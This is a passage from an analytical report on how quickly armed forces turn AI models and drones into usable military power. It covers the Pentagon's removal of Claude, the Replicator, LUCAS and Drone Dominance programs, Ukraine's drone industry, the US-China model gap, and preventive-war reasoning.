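Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court opinion. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on February 26, two days before US forces began using Claude against Iran. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

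Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had used two separate laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the August ruling, by a California judge, rejected only one of the two designations, calling it "unlawful retaliation". On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further appeal, according to *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026).

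The removal gives a second measure of how long it takes to change the model inside a working system. The department expected to need about seven months, a month more than the order allowed. It already had the platform, the data connections, trained users and an order from senior leaders. In March, Michael said the change was difficult because integration with classified systems takes a lot of work, and promised that "never again we'll be single-threaded with any one model".

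## Drones: telling hardware delays from organizational ones

Replacing Claude required little new hardware, but a drone force needs factories, parts and crews as well as new ways of fighting. Drones therefore make it easier to separate hardware delays from organizational ones, because analysts can ask what would have happened if only the hardware, or only the organization, had been better.

### Replicator

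On August 28, 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that the Replicator Initiative would deliver "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, cheap enough for commanders to risk losing, within 18 to 24 months. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that when the 24 months ran out, current and former officials put the number in the hundreds.

Replicator had started quickly. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) is an insiders' defense of the program (Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter). The Pentagon normally takes one to two years to confirm a military need and choose a system to meet it, because each office waits for the one before it to finish. Replicator's staff put the offices on the same secure call, and Hicks approved the first systems in December 2023. Units began receiving them in May 2024, nine months after the program was announced.

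Money was harder to arrange because Replicator had no budget line of its own. Hicks planned to spend about $1 billion over two years, starting with funds that Congress had approved for other purposes. Congress then passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked to move $300 million from elsewhere and secured another $200 million in the 2024 budget. Steckler reports that because the money came through the military services, they required the Replicator team to use existing contracts instead of faster ones.

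But a shortage of money does not fully explain the low numbers. Most of the drones delivered were AeroVironment Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each. At that price, half of the planned $1 billion would have bought 5,000.

Steckler, who interviewed two officials involved in Replicator, also criticizes the choice of drones. A committee of the services ran the selection, and its officers may have lacked technical expertise. The Switchblade had already performed poorly against Russian jamming in Ukraine, which Steckler attributes to limited early testing. That is a warning for the department, which has since cut most of its central test office. Hicks and Sherman defend giving the services this role because Senate appropriators wanted it and earlier centrally run projects had done little to change the services' own purchasing offices in a lasting way. The committee's choices probably affected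 which drones arrived more than when they arrived.

The Replicator team also had to deal with one office that handled the Switchblade as an aircraft and another that handled it as a munition, but Steckler does not estimate how much delay this caused.

The best evidence of an industrial delay comes from T.S. Allen, who directed the first round of Replicator until about June 2025. Allen said that by then the program had delivered hundreds of drones and put "thousands more on contract", and that they were "still rolling off the assembly line", according to Aviation Today (2025). Faster factories would therefore have raised the number delivered by August, but so would placing the same orders six months earlier. Production followed ordering, so the time spent on each delayed delivery. A better organization might also have ordered drones that were cheaper and easier to build.

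The United States would not have gained usable military power just by meeting the delivery target, because the drones came without doctrine for using them. Hicks and Sherman report some progress toward using them. The first units had finished training on their new equipment by August 2024, and in December 2025 the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific said they were "exercising to it live". Neither statement shows how well the units could fight with the drones. Hicks and Sherman, who left the Pentagon in January 2025, do not know whether Replicator met its target by the deadline.

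### LUCAS

In October 2023 Greenwalt told a House committee that the Pentagon could not meet Replicator's timetable "except in very limited circumstances". The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) may be one such case. It is an American version of the Iranian Shahed, a long-range drone that destroys itself when it hits its target.

SpektreWorks, an Arizona company with possibly as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS drones in the summer of 2025, according to Steckler. US forces had the drones at a base in the Middle East by late November and launched one from a ship in December. They used LUCAS in combat when the war with Iran began on February 28, 2026.

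Several things made this possible. SpektreWorks was copying a weapon that had already worked in war. The contract came through a program set up in 2022 to speed up purchases of new technology, which probably spared the company a wait for a new budget line. The Pentagon needed to prepare only one specialized unit, which it sent to the Middle East before the war.

The timetable is less impressive if it includes earlier development. The New Arab's *US debuts suicide drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement* (2026) reports that the Pentagon showed LUCAS to the public in July 2025, about when the contract was signed. The drone was therefore largely designed before the timetable began.

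There were also very few LUCAS drones. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the stock was "in the dozens" and that LUCAS was not in full-rate production, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut*. If all of it were spent on drones, $30 million would buy about 860 at the reported price of $35,000 each, or about 545 at the higher reported price of $55,000.

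Hardware was the delay that limited larger-scale use of LUCAS drones in March 2026. US forces could have fired more of them at Iran with a faster factory alone, at least until they ran short of crews, whereas more crews and better doctrine would not have helped because the additional crews would have had no drones to launch.

It is still uncertain whether the Pentagon can remove that delay. The government owns the design, so it can hire other manufacturers. Bloomberg Government reported in March that the Pentagon intended to expand production (*Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War*, 2026). In November the Pentagon was still testing ways to do this. It gave Machina $9 million to prove that robots could build LUCAS at remote sites (Altman, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*, 2026). Money may become less of a problem if Congress approves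 the $75 billion that the Pentagon requested for drones and defenses against them (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask*, 2026).

The organizational work is also unfinished. The Army wants ordinary units in Europe and the Pacific to fire LUCAS at targets such as warships, but its plan was still "taking shape" in October (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries*). If production grows quickly, the lack of a settled plan could become the next main cause of delay.

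### The Drone Dominance competition

For smaller drones, the Pentagon has tried to fix purchasing and production together. Its Drone Dominance program holds four competitions, known as Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly and score companies' drones. The Pentagon then buys from the winners. The program aims to give industry a large, predictable market in which prices fall as orders grow.

The plan has already become less ambitious. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* described the original version. The program's managers gave the Senate newer figures in February 2026 in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (West and Metz, 2026).

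| Plan | Drones | Money | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original two-year plan | About 340,000 | $1 billion | About $2,900 |
| Plan of February 2026 | Over 200,000 by January 2028 | $1.1 billion | Up to $5,500 |
| First order, within that plan | 30,000 | About $150 million | About $5,000 |

Purchasing moved quickly. Twenty-five companies began competing at Fort Benning, Georgia, on February 18, and the contest ended in early March. SkyFall, a Ukrainian company working with the British firm Skycutter, came first with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the next entry.

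Deliveries were slower. By mid-June the Pentagon had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more drones, according to *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026). Those 2,000 are about 7 percent of the planned first order. In August, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) attributed the slow deliveries to a lack of parts. West and Metz had warned in February that the new demand might strain American parts makers.

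This is a clearer case of hardware delay than Replicator. The Pentagon had chosen the winners within weeks, so choosing faster would have saved very little time, while a better supply of parts would have brought deliveries forward. Purchasing reform had shortened selection enough that the supply of parts became the main limit on deliveries.

The Pentagon has kept placing larger orders anyway. In June it tested drones from 49 manufacturers and advanced 19 companies to the second Gauntlet (sUAS News, *Ukrainian company General Cherry advances to the second stage*, 2026). Neros and Perennial Autonomy scored highest (Terrill, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*, 2026). The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026), twice the first order, although the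 first winners were still short of parts in August.

### Ukraine's front line and its drone makers

Ukraine has gone further than the United States in both production and organization. Steckler reported in August 2026 that Ukraine was making hundreds of thousands of drones a month and using about 9,000 a day, or roughly 270,000 a month. The Congressional Research Service cited an earlier estimate that Ukraine was using up to 10,000 a month.

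Much of the improvement comes from fast feedback between soldiers and manufacturers. Ukraine can approve a drone in as little as two weeks, so a manufacturer can get a new version to the front while the problem it addresses still matters. Soldiers use it against an enemy who is trying to jam it, and they abandon it if it fails, so the manufacturer has to fix the fault or lose the customer.

When Russian jammers cut the radio link between pilots and drones, makers connected more drones to their pilots by fiber-optic cable, which jammers can't block. Others added software that keeps a drone flying toward the target its pilot selected if the link fails. Some American drones also struggled in Ukraine at first. Companies owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, succeeded after developing and testing their drones on the battlefield, and those drones have since flown thousands of missions.

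Guidance software can be cheap. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells modules for about $300 per drone. A March 2025 CSIS report cited by Steckler found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Taking the middle of each range, 100 arrivals would require:

without AI guidance: 100 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 667 drones

with AI guidance: 100 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 133 drones

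If a drone costs $500 without the module and $800 with it, the cost of 100 arrivals falls from about $333,000 to about $107,000, and Ukraine would need only a fifth as many flights. The savings per destroyed target are probably smaller, because a drone that reaches its target may still miss. The CSIS report found that precision remained low.

Hardware and organization have both held Ukraine back, at different times. Early in the war, cheap drones were available, but some senior leaders considered them too crude, and Russia gained an advantage. More drones would have done little to change those leaders' minds. Once they relented, Ukraine could expand production because it had cheap labor and Chinese parts. Ukraine could approve drones in two weeks, but this would have mattered far less if factories had been able to build only a few hundred.

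It is harder to tell whether drones or pilots are scarcer now. If only the 50,000 pilots trained in 2025 flew the 9,000 drones used each day, each pilot would fly one every five or six days. That suggests more drones would help, but many of those pilots may have been killed, injured or moved to other work, and Ukraine is still recruiting.

More drones also create organizational problems. With hundreds in the air at once, Ukrainian units interfere with one another's radio frequencies and sometimes hit friendly drones. Engineers can spend hours making new software work on a hand-built drone. There is also a simple shortage of catapults, which larger drones need for takeoff and which break after about 20 launches.

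### The F-16s promised to Ukraine

The F-16, by contrast, offers few of these shortcuts. Ukraine waited 15 months for its first F-16s. Its pilots trained during the wait but still needed several more months before they could fly the jets consistently.

With better training alone, pilots would still have had to wait for the jets, though they might have skipped some of the later months of learning. How much earlier delivery would have helped depends on when the pilots were ready. Steckler does not say when the first ones finished their initial training, so the 15-month wait can't be divided precisely between training and delivery.

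Ukraine could not solve this problem the way it had with small drones. A new drone pilot can crash many cheap drones while learning, but an F-16 crash may kill the pilot and destroys one of a small number of aircraft. Learning by trial and error is therefore much slower on expensive systems, however willing the organization is to change.

### Chinese parts and American wages

Small drones are cheap in Ukraine partly because their makers can buy Chinese parts. Chinese drones account for more than 80 percent of the world market and 90 percent of the US commercial market. The United States depends on China for batteries and for rare-earth minerals, which go into the magnets of electric motors. China is also on course to dominate production of the older, simpler chips that drones use for flight control, communications and sensors.

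US rules restrict Chinese components in weapons, but some drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries and controllers. West and Metz expected the Pentagon to exclude motors and batteries from restricted countries starting with the second Drone Dominance competition. The exclusion should eventually reduce dependence on China, but it could worsen the shortage of parts in the meantime.

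The rule makes it difficult to separate hardware delays from policy delays. The Pentagon could get parts sooner by allowing more Chinese ones, so part of the delay is a choice. But a force that relied on those parts could lose its supply in a war with China. Building alternative factories takes longer than changing a rule, and Steckler warns that it could be too late to start once a war has begun.

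Wages also make American drones more expensive. A Ukrainian drone maker told Steckler that its average worker earned $500 a month, while a comparable American worker earns more than $5,000. One manufacturer said that avoiding Chinese components made building a drone in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". The gap seems much smaller for complete drones. The Pentagon planned to pay about $5,000 per drone in its first Drone Dominance order, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000, though the models differ. A rich country can pay more, but building battery factories and training workers still takes time.

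Larger drones face their own shortages. Austin Gray, an executive at the unmanned-ship builder Blue Water Autonomy, told Steckler that some motor components have only two or three suppliers in the world. The company also has to compete with AI data centers for engines, because manufacturers such as Caterpillar build the same engines for the centers' generators. The AI boom can therefore make some military hardware harder to get, even as it improves military software.

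The Army hopes to overcome these limits. According to Hicks and Sherman, its secretary said in November 2025 that it would try to buy at least a million drones in two to three years. A million would be about 28,000 to 42,000 a month, between a tenth and a sixth of Ukraine's recent rate of use. The Army is not fighting a war on that scale and could stockpile drones in peacetime, but some would become outdated as jammers and drones changed.

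### Why full autonomy is still rare

Better autonomy could reduce the need for pilots and make jamming less effective. Most drones in Ukraine still have a human pilot, and some need a whole crew. Ukraine's top commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2025 that AI was in use "virtually everywhere" but could make mistakes.

The most capable AI models run in data centers, which a drone cannot reach once it loses its radio link. A fully autonomous drone has to carry its own computer, and a more powerful computer adds weight, uses more of the battery and raises the price. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that run on these small onboard computers perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Models that can reason about a scene run much too slowly on such computers for combat.

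A drone that recognizes a tank must also determine whether it is already destroyed, whose it is, and whether it is real. Russian and Ukrainian troops use inflatable decoys, smoke and cloaks that hide body heat. In one American test, marines fooled an AI camera by hiding under cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Satellite images help high-flying drones navigate without GPS, but a small drone flying just above the ground has no equivalent map.

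Training data for these situations is scarce. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and it still uses remote workers to help the cars in difficult situations. Armed forces have nothing comparable for a future battlefield, where the enemy will also try to act in ways the training data doesn't cover.

Swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, have similar limits. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated", and Steckler reports that at least one pilot still controls each swarm. Even so, Shield AI said in May that the Pentagon had chosen its swarm software for LUCAS (DefenseScoop, 2026).

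Larger aircraft have fewer of these problems because they can carry better sensors and computers. Steckler expects capable autonomy soon in aircraft such as Anduril's YFQ-44A, which is designed to fly alongside piloted fighters, but thinks small drones still need major advances in models, chips and batteries. The United States could therefore end up with many cheap drones flown by people and far fewer large autonomous ones. In that case, building more factories for small drones would also mean training more pilots.

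## Whether rivals absorb AI faster, and what they may do meanwhile

The delays that slow the United States cost it an advantage only if its rivals have shorter ones. A country can release the better model and still be second to turn that kind of model into usable military power. Its fielded lead, meaning how many months earlier it reaches that point, depends on three durations:

fielded lead = model lead + rival's absorption time − own absorption time

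The rival first waits for a comparable model, which takes as long as the model lead, and then has to absorb it. In an invented example, the leader is seven months ahead in models and needs 36 months to absorb one, while the rival needs 24:

7 + 24 − 36 = −5 months

The rival finishes in month 31, five months before the leader.

The formula is a simplification. A rival can connect its data and train its staff on an older model while it waits for a better one, much as the Maven team built its platform before it had Claude. It may also not need a model as good as its opponent's. Aaron Estes, a former US defense and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to speed of deployment and access to operational data. For drones, the formula would also have to include the time each side needs to build them.

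### The gap between US and Chinese models

Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed the best US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. In 2026 tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading US models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of six months.

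Other estimates are much lower. According to Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), the gap "has effectively closed", with the top US model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi put the model at least four months behind and probably six.

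Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test, as CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two US models illustrate:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced high-school mathematics | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| Rewriting programs in another computer language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| Exploiting known software flaws | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

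All three models score near the maximum on the two easier tests, so there is little room for a difference. The gap is wide on the harder tests, which are closer to military work. Kimi K3 also did worse than the best US models in cyberattack tests. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best US models completed 28.5.

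A change of test can also move a model far in the rankings. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a commentary on why US models are pulling ahead again, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth with the testing company Artificial Analysis before the company added harder software and research tasks in October. In early December no Chinese model was in the top ten, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a smaller deficit of 11 to 12 points, and reports that on another index the model took only 93 days to match an earlier US model.

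About seven months is still a reasonable central estimate of how far Chinese models trail US ones, but the gap depends partly on US policy. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they gain from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or by training on the outputs of US models. If Washington cut off those gains, the gap would probably grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could reach nine months.

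The relevant model for a military is the best one it can use. Anyone can download open-weight models, and the best of these have trailed closed models by only four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Any armed force, including Russia's, can run such a model on its own secure machines. The supplier cannot then withdraw it, whereas Anthropic could withhold Claude. China may also have models that outsiders have never tested.

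### How much absorption times could change the result

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race, because AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the US defense budget. Nobody has measured that competition well. In the United States alone, Maven took five years and adding Claude took 15 months, a difference of 45 months, which is more than six times the average model lead. China publishes no comparable dates.

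The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's range of model leads, with invented absorption times. A negative number means the rival finishes first.

| Model lead | Leader 36 months, rival 24 | Both 36 months | Leader 24 months, rival 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −8 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | −5 | 7 | 19 |
| 14 months | 2 | 14 | 26 |

If two rivals take equally long to absorb AI into their armed forces, the one with the better models keeps its whole lead, however many years absorption takes. A lead of a few months is small only compared with the possible difference between their absorption times. The Cipher Brief therefore overstates its case when it calls such a lead "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint" because armed forces take years to absorb AI.

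Delays of only months can matter when a military updates its AI models. If China could install a new model in its own systems immediately, a US replacement as slow as the Pentagon's seven-month move off Claude would erase the average US lead. Meeting the Pentagon's 30-day target would preserve about six months of that lead.

### China

In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz worries that China will reach each advance later but adopt it faster, because US budgeting and bureaucracy are slow. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that military-civil fusion gives commercial AI an established route into China's armed forces, and that a central authority sets technical standards for civilian and military users together. Both could speed adoption, and common standards could spare China the repeated testing that slows the US services.

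China also has many of the people needed to adapt a general model to a particular military task. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that this skill spreads much more slowly than ideas because engineers learn it inside an organization. China produces nearly twice as many science and engineering PhDs as the United States. Its share of top AI researchers rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022, while the US share fell from 59 to 42 percent. Like Ding's count of universities, these figures do not measure how many of these researchers and graduates work on military problems.

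There is less evidence of actual military use. DeepSeek's models are part of an effort to modernize the Chinese military's healthcare system. Under Horowitz's theory, any competent force should adopt such routine uses quickly. In March 2026, unmanned L30 boats practiced coordinated patrols and interceptions off the city of Zhuhai. Such an exercise shows that the boats can work together, but not that ordinary crews could use them against an enemy who jams their signals.

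Ruzic also cites two articles by Wang Ronghui in the military newspaper *PLA Daily*, from 2023 and 2025, on "dissipative warfare", which means creating disorder in an opponent's military, political and economic systems faster than the opponent can deal with it. In Ruzic's reading, human review and certification in Western forces give China an opening. The articles are evidence of what some Chinese officers are thinking about, but they do not establish that units have trained to fight this way. Ruzic acknowledges that the account of China is deduced from outside because Chinese institutions are opaque.

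Central direction has not removed the bureaucratic delays that Lee found, and an order from the top can produce activity without producing a useful tool. Scharre gives the example of VRYAN, a Soviet intelligence system from the 1980s that was supposed to predict a surprise US attack from signs such as blood bank stocks. The KGB judged its agents by how much information they sent in, so the agents fed the system worthless reports.

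Chinese officers may have similar reasons to report success. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. A purge can remove opponents of change, but it can also discourage those who remain from admitting that a favored project is failing. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so its forces have had little chance to discover such failures in combat. The United States, by contrast, learned from using Maven in Somalia, Ukraine and Iran.

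Chips are another limit, because a military needs them to run models as well as to train them. The United States has over 4,000 data centers to China's roughly 400, and its largest cloud companies invest about five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. China has more than twice as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States, but this will help only if it can get enough chips. Washington has cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but by mid-2026 no chips had arrived, partly because Beijing was steering its companies toward domestic suppliers. Beijing could still reserve scarce chips for the armed forces, so a national shortage need not delay a small number of military uses.

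This evidence makes it plausible that China could absorb AI quickly for uses that a central office can order and supply, but it does not support an estimate in months.

### Russia and the Lancet

Ruzic's main argument is that scarcity led Russia to make better choices than the West made with abundant resources. Sanctions cut Russia off from advanced parts, so it accepted technical risk, tested weapons in battle and built cheap ones in quantity. The main example is the Lancet, a $30,000 to $35,000 single-use attack drone like LUCAS. Open-source trackers recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes through mid-2024, and Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 percent. Ruzic writes that the manufacturer responds within weeks when operators report a problem such as insufficient range.

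The hit rate is weak evidence because it comes from Russia, and Ruzic concedes that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how often the Lancet fails. But the cost argument does not depend on that rate. If only one Lancet in ten destroyed its target, Russia would spend up to $350,000 for each target destroyed, still far less than the value of an artillery piece worth several million dollars.

The data do not establish that scarcity caused the improvements. Russia came under severe sanctions and began a large war in the same year, so the improvements could have come from constant feedback in combat instead. Ruzic calls Ukraine the fastest-adapting military AI system in the world, although it receives Western money and parts. Ruzic also says that China can make the same choices while rich. Scarcity also did harm. The Lancet relied on smuggled Nvidia computer modules, and interruptions to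 the supply of Western parts disrupted production and lowered quality.

Ruzic's comparison of speeds is also uneven, setting adaptation cycles of six to 18 months on the Russian side and elsewhere against Western programs of five to ten years. The short cycles include upgrades to existing weapons, while the long ones cover new systems from first concept to deployment. US forces can also upgrade weapons quickly in combat. The Navy's 55 software updates during the fighting with the Houthis came about every eight days on average.

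Ruzic recommends that the Pentagon judge weapons by their cost per effect, which is total cost divided by the number of confirmed results. A $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, ten times as much as a $30,000 munition that always hits. The measure would expose expensive systems that achieve little. But it leaves out the Reaper's surveillance work, and the cheap munition needs another aircraft to find its target. In January 2026, for instance, a Lancet munition destroyed a Gepard anti-aircraft gun using coordinates from a separate reconnaissance drone.

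The Lancet case is therefore better evidence for testing in battle and buying in quantity than for scarcity. Because the Lancet is a munition, the case also provides little evidence of how fast a Russian headquarters could absorb an AI planning model.

### NATO

An alliance adds delays because each member buys its own equipment and trains its own forces. Suppose three members could use a shared AI planning system after 24, 30 and 48 months respectively. An operation that needs all three on the system would wait 48 months. The two faster members could start after 30 months, but only by leaving the third out of the system.

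Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed senior alliance officials and found several obstacles. NATO has trouble specifying what it needs while the technology is still changing. It is short of technical experts and took some off other work to write its technology strategy. New tools can also threaten existing equipment and established suppliers. NATO can publish principles for responsible AI use but has to rely on national authorities to check that members follow them.

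NATO's own funds are small. Its accelerator for start-ups, DIANA, had a budget of €50 million, compared with over $4 billion for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Twenty-three members also pledged €1 billion over 15 years to an innovation fund, an average of less than €3 million each per year. The United States spends several times more on emerging technology than all of Europe. Herzog and Kunertova warn that allied forces could find it harder to fight together if the United States moves ahead alone. Faster US absorption of AI could therefore weaken the alliance in this respect, even as it strengthens its largest member.

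NATO can also save its members time, because small countries can adopt its technical standards and draw on its expertise without developing their own. In April 2025 NATO announced that it had bought a version of Maven for its own command, six months after setting out the requirement. Some members are also learning from Ukraine. A British defense minister called for cutting procurement times from six years to two, and British drone deliveries to Ukraine rose from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025, according to Ruzic.

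### Why a visible lag could lead to war

A rival that expects to fall behind may prefer to fight before the leader has absorbed its new technology. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave the standard explanation of why bargaining might fail to avert a preventive war like this. A state that expects to grow stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can force it to keep the promise, and its rival knows this.

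In a simplified example with invented numbers, two states dispute something worth 100 points to each, and a war would take 10 points from each. Today they are evenly matched, but the rival's chance of winning will fall to 20 percent once the leader has absorbed its AI.

rival's expected result from fighting now = 50 − 10 = 40

leader's expected result from fighting later = 80 − 10 = 70

The leader could promise to leave the rival 45 points, which is more than the 40 the rival can expect from fighting now. But the leader would then keep only 55 and could expect 70 from a later war, so it would have a reason to break the promise. The most it would willingly leave the rival later is 30, so the rival does better by fighting now.

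This temptation exists during the time a military takes to absorb a new model. Companies announce new models publicly, but the military effects may be years away, and any foreign government can read in GAO's published reports how slowly the Pentagon buys weapons. The country with the better model could also have a reason to act early if it is about to fall behind, as it is in the example of the five-month deficit.

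A long lag also gives a rival a reason to wait, because the feared lead may never appear. The rival might catch up, or the leader might misuse its technology. Suppose the rival expects 50 points if the balance stays even and 30 if the leader gains its advantage, and q is the probability that the leader does:

expected result from waiting = 30q + 50(1 − q) = 50 − 20q

Fighting now is worth 40 points to the rival, so it should wait unless it thinks the leader is more likely than not to gain the advantage. A higher cost of war strengthens the case for peace. If war cost each side 30 points, fighting now would give the rival only 20. The leader could expect only 50 from a later war, so it would prefer to keep its promise and its 55 points. Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war far above 30 points.

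### Horowitz's three assumptions about a strike

Some people in the AI industry have suggested that China might attack the United States to stop it from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that this scenario depends on three assumptions, all of which he doubts.

Horowitz expects AI capability to keep growing, without a sudden jump for whoever reaches AGI first. The US lead has varied since 2023 without becoming permanent, which fits that expectation. The strongest reason to doubt Horowitz is that AI now helps to develop its successors. 祁 argues that this recursive self-improvement could be why US companies are pulling away, and thezvi notes that each month of lead now contains more progress than it used to. Even so, a sudden jump in a laboratory would reach most military units gradually, because they would still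 need data, training and permission to use it. Cyberattack is the most likely exception. Scharre expects the fastest adoption there because software can act without new vehicles or weapons.

A strike also makes sense only if the attacker would gain nothing from coming second. That condition is hard to meet when the follower is typically only months behind and can download models nearly as good as the best. The Soviet Union was second to build an atomic bomb and still became a nuclear power. According to Horowitz, an attacker would have to be almost certain that it could not catch up and that the leader's AI would cancel out the attacker's nuclear deterrent. US measures that slow Chinese companies lengthen the US lead in models, but they also weaken China's confidence that it can catch up, which could make Beijing more likely to think there is nothing to gain from second place.

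The remaining assumption is that the attacker can see a rival's progress well enough to know what to hit and when. An attacker can see public releases and benchmark scores, but mostly can't see companies' internal models or a military's classified software. Data centers are easier to find, though the United States has thousands of them and a company can keep copies of a model in several places.

Poor visibility into a rival's AI makes a strike harder to plan, but it does not always make war less likely. Scharre points out that countries can count each other's ships and aircraft but cannot easily tell whose algorithms are better. Wars can start when two sides disagree about which is stronger, and a government that overestimates its own AI might think it can win.

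Horowitz considers an attack out of the blue on a nuclear-armed country extremely unlikely, since leaders usually look for other options. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, suggested that a closer precedent was the campaign against Iran's nuclear program in the 2000s and 2010s, which included assassinations and sabotage with the computer program Stuxnet. Horowitz replied that AI companies probably already face theft attempts every day, but that sabotage on the scale of Stuxnet is very hard. A rival only months behind would get a comparable model sooner by stealing one or training on its outputs, and either would be easier than fighting a war.

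## The argument that absorption is the binding delay

Stealing a model would save a rival months of development, but it would still have to absorb the model. How much the theft was worth would depend on whether absorption, rather than the technology or the hardware, sets the date when AI becomes usable military power. Horowitz, Ding and Steckler each supply parts of the case that it does. Put together, the case has five premises:

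1. Civilian AI models can already do militarily valuable work.
2. Most of that value requires changed organizations, not a new tool added to old ones.
3. Such change takes longer than making the equipment.
4. Neither war nor AI itself will shorten the change enough to matter.
5. Armed forces cannot bypass the change.

Even if all five premises hold, faster production would still help wherever units can learn only on the finished equipment. The premises may also hold for only some uses of AI.

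### Premise 1: the models are already useful

In ChinaTalk's interview with Horowitz, Shashank Joshi, the defense editor of *The Economist*, divides military AI into insight, autonomy and decision support. Insight includes finding Russian tanks in satellite images. Autonomy means a machine acts with little or no supervision. Decision support helps commanders coordinate sensors, weapons and units. The Iran campaign is good evidence that AI already helps with insight and decision support. The Pentagon also expects it to help with everyday work (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

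Critics doubt that the models are reliable enough for more than this. Steckler points out that language models still invent facts and that AI agents are not yet consistent enough for high-stakes decisions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data from inside AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the task lengths estimated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times longer than Google found. Military work is probably at least as messy as research at an AI company.

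A model that makes mistakes can still be valuable if somebody checks its output. Lieutenant General Lawrence Ferguson, who commands US Army special operations forces, told senators in May 2026 that AI was a "tool for queuing human action" and not a replacement for human decisions. The premise that the technology is already good enough is therefore sound for analysis, planning and office work. It is much weaker for small autonomous drones, where the technology may still be the binding delay.

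### Premise 2: most of the value requires reorganization

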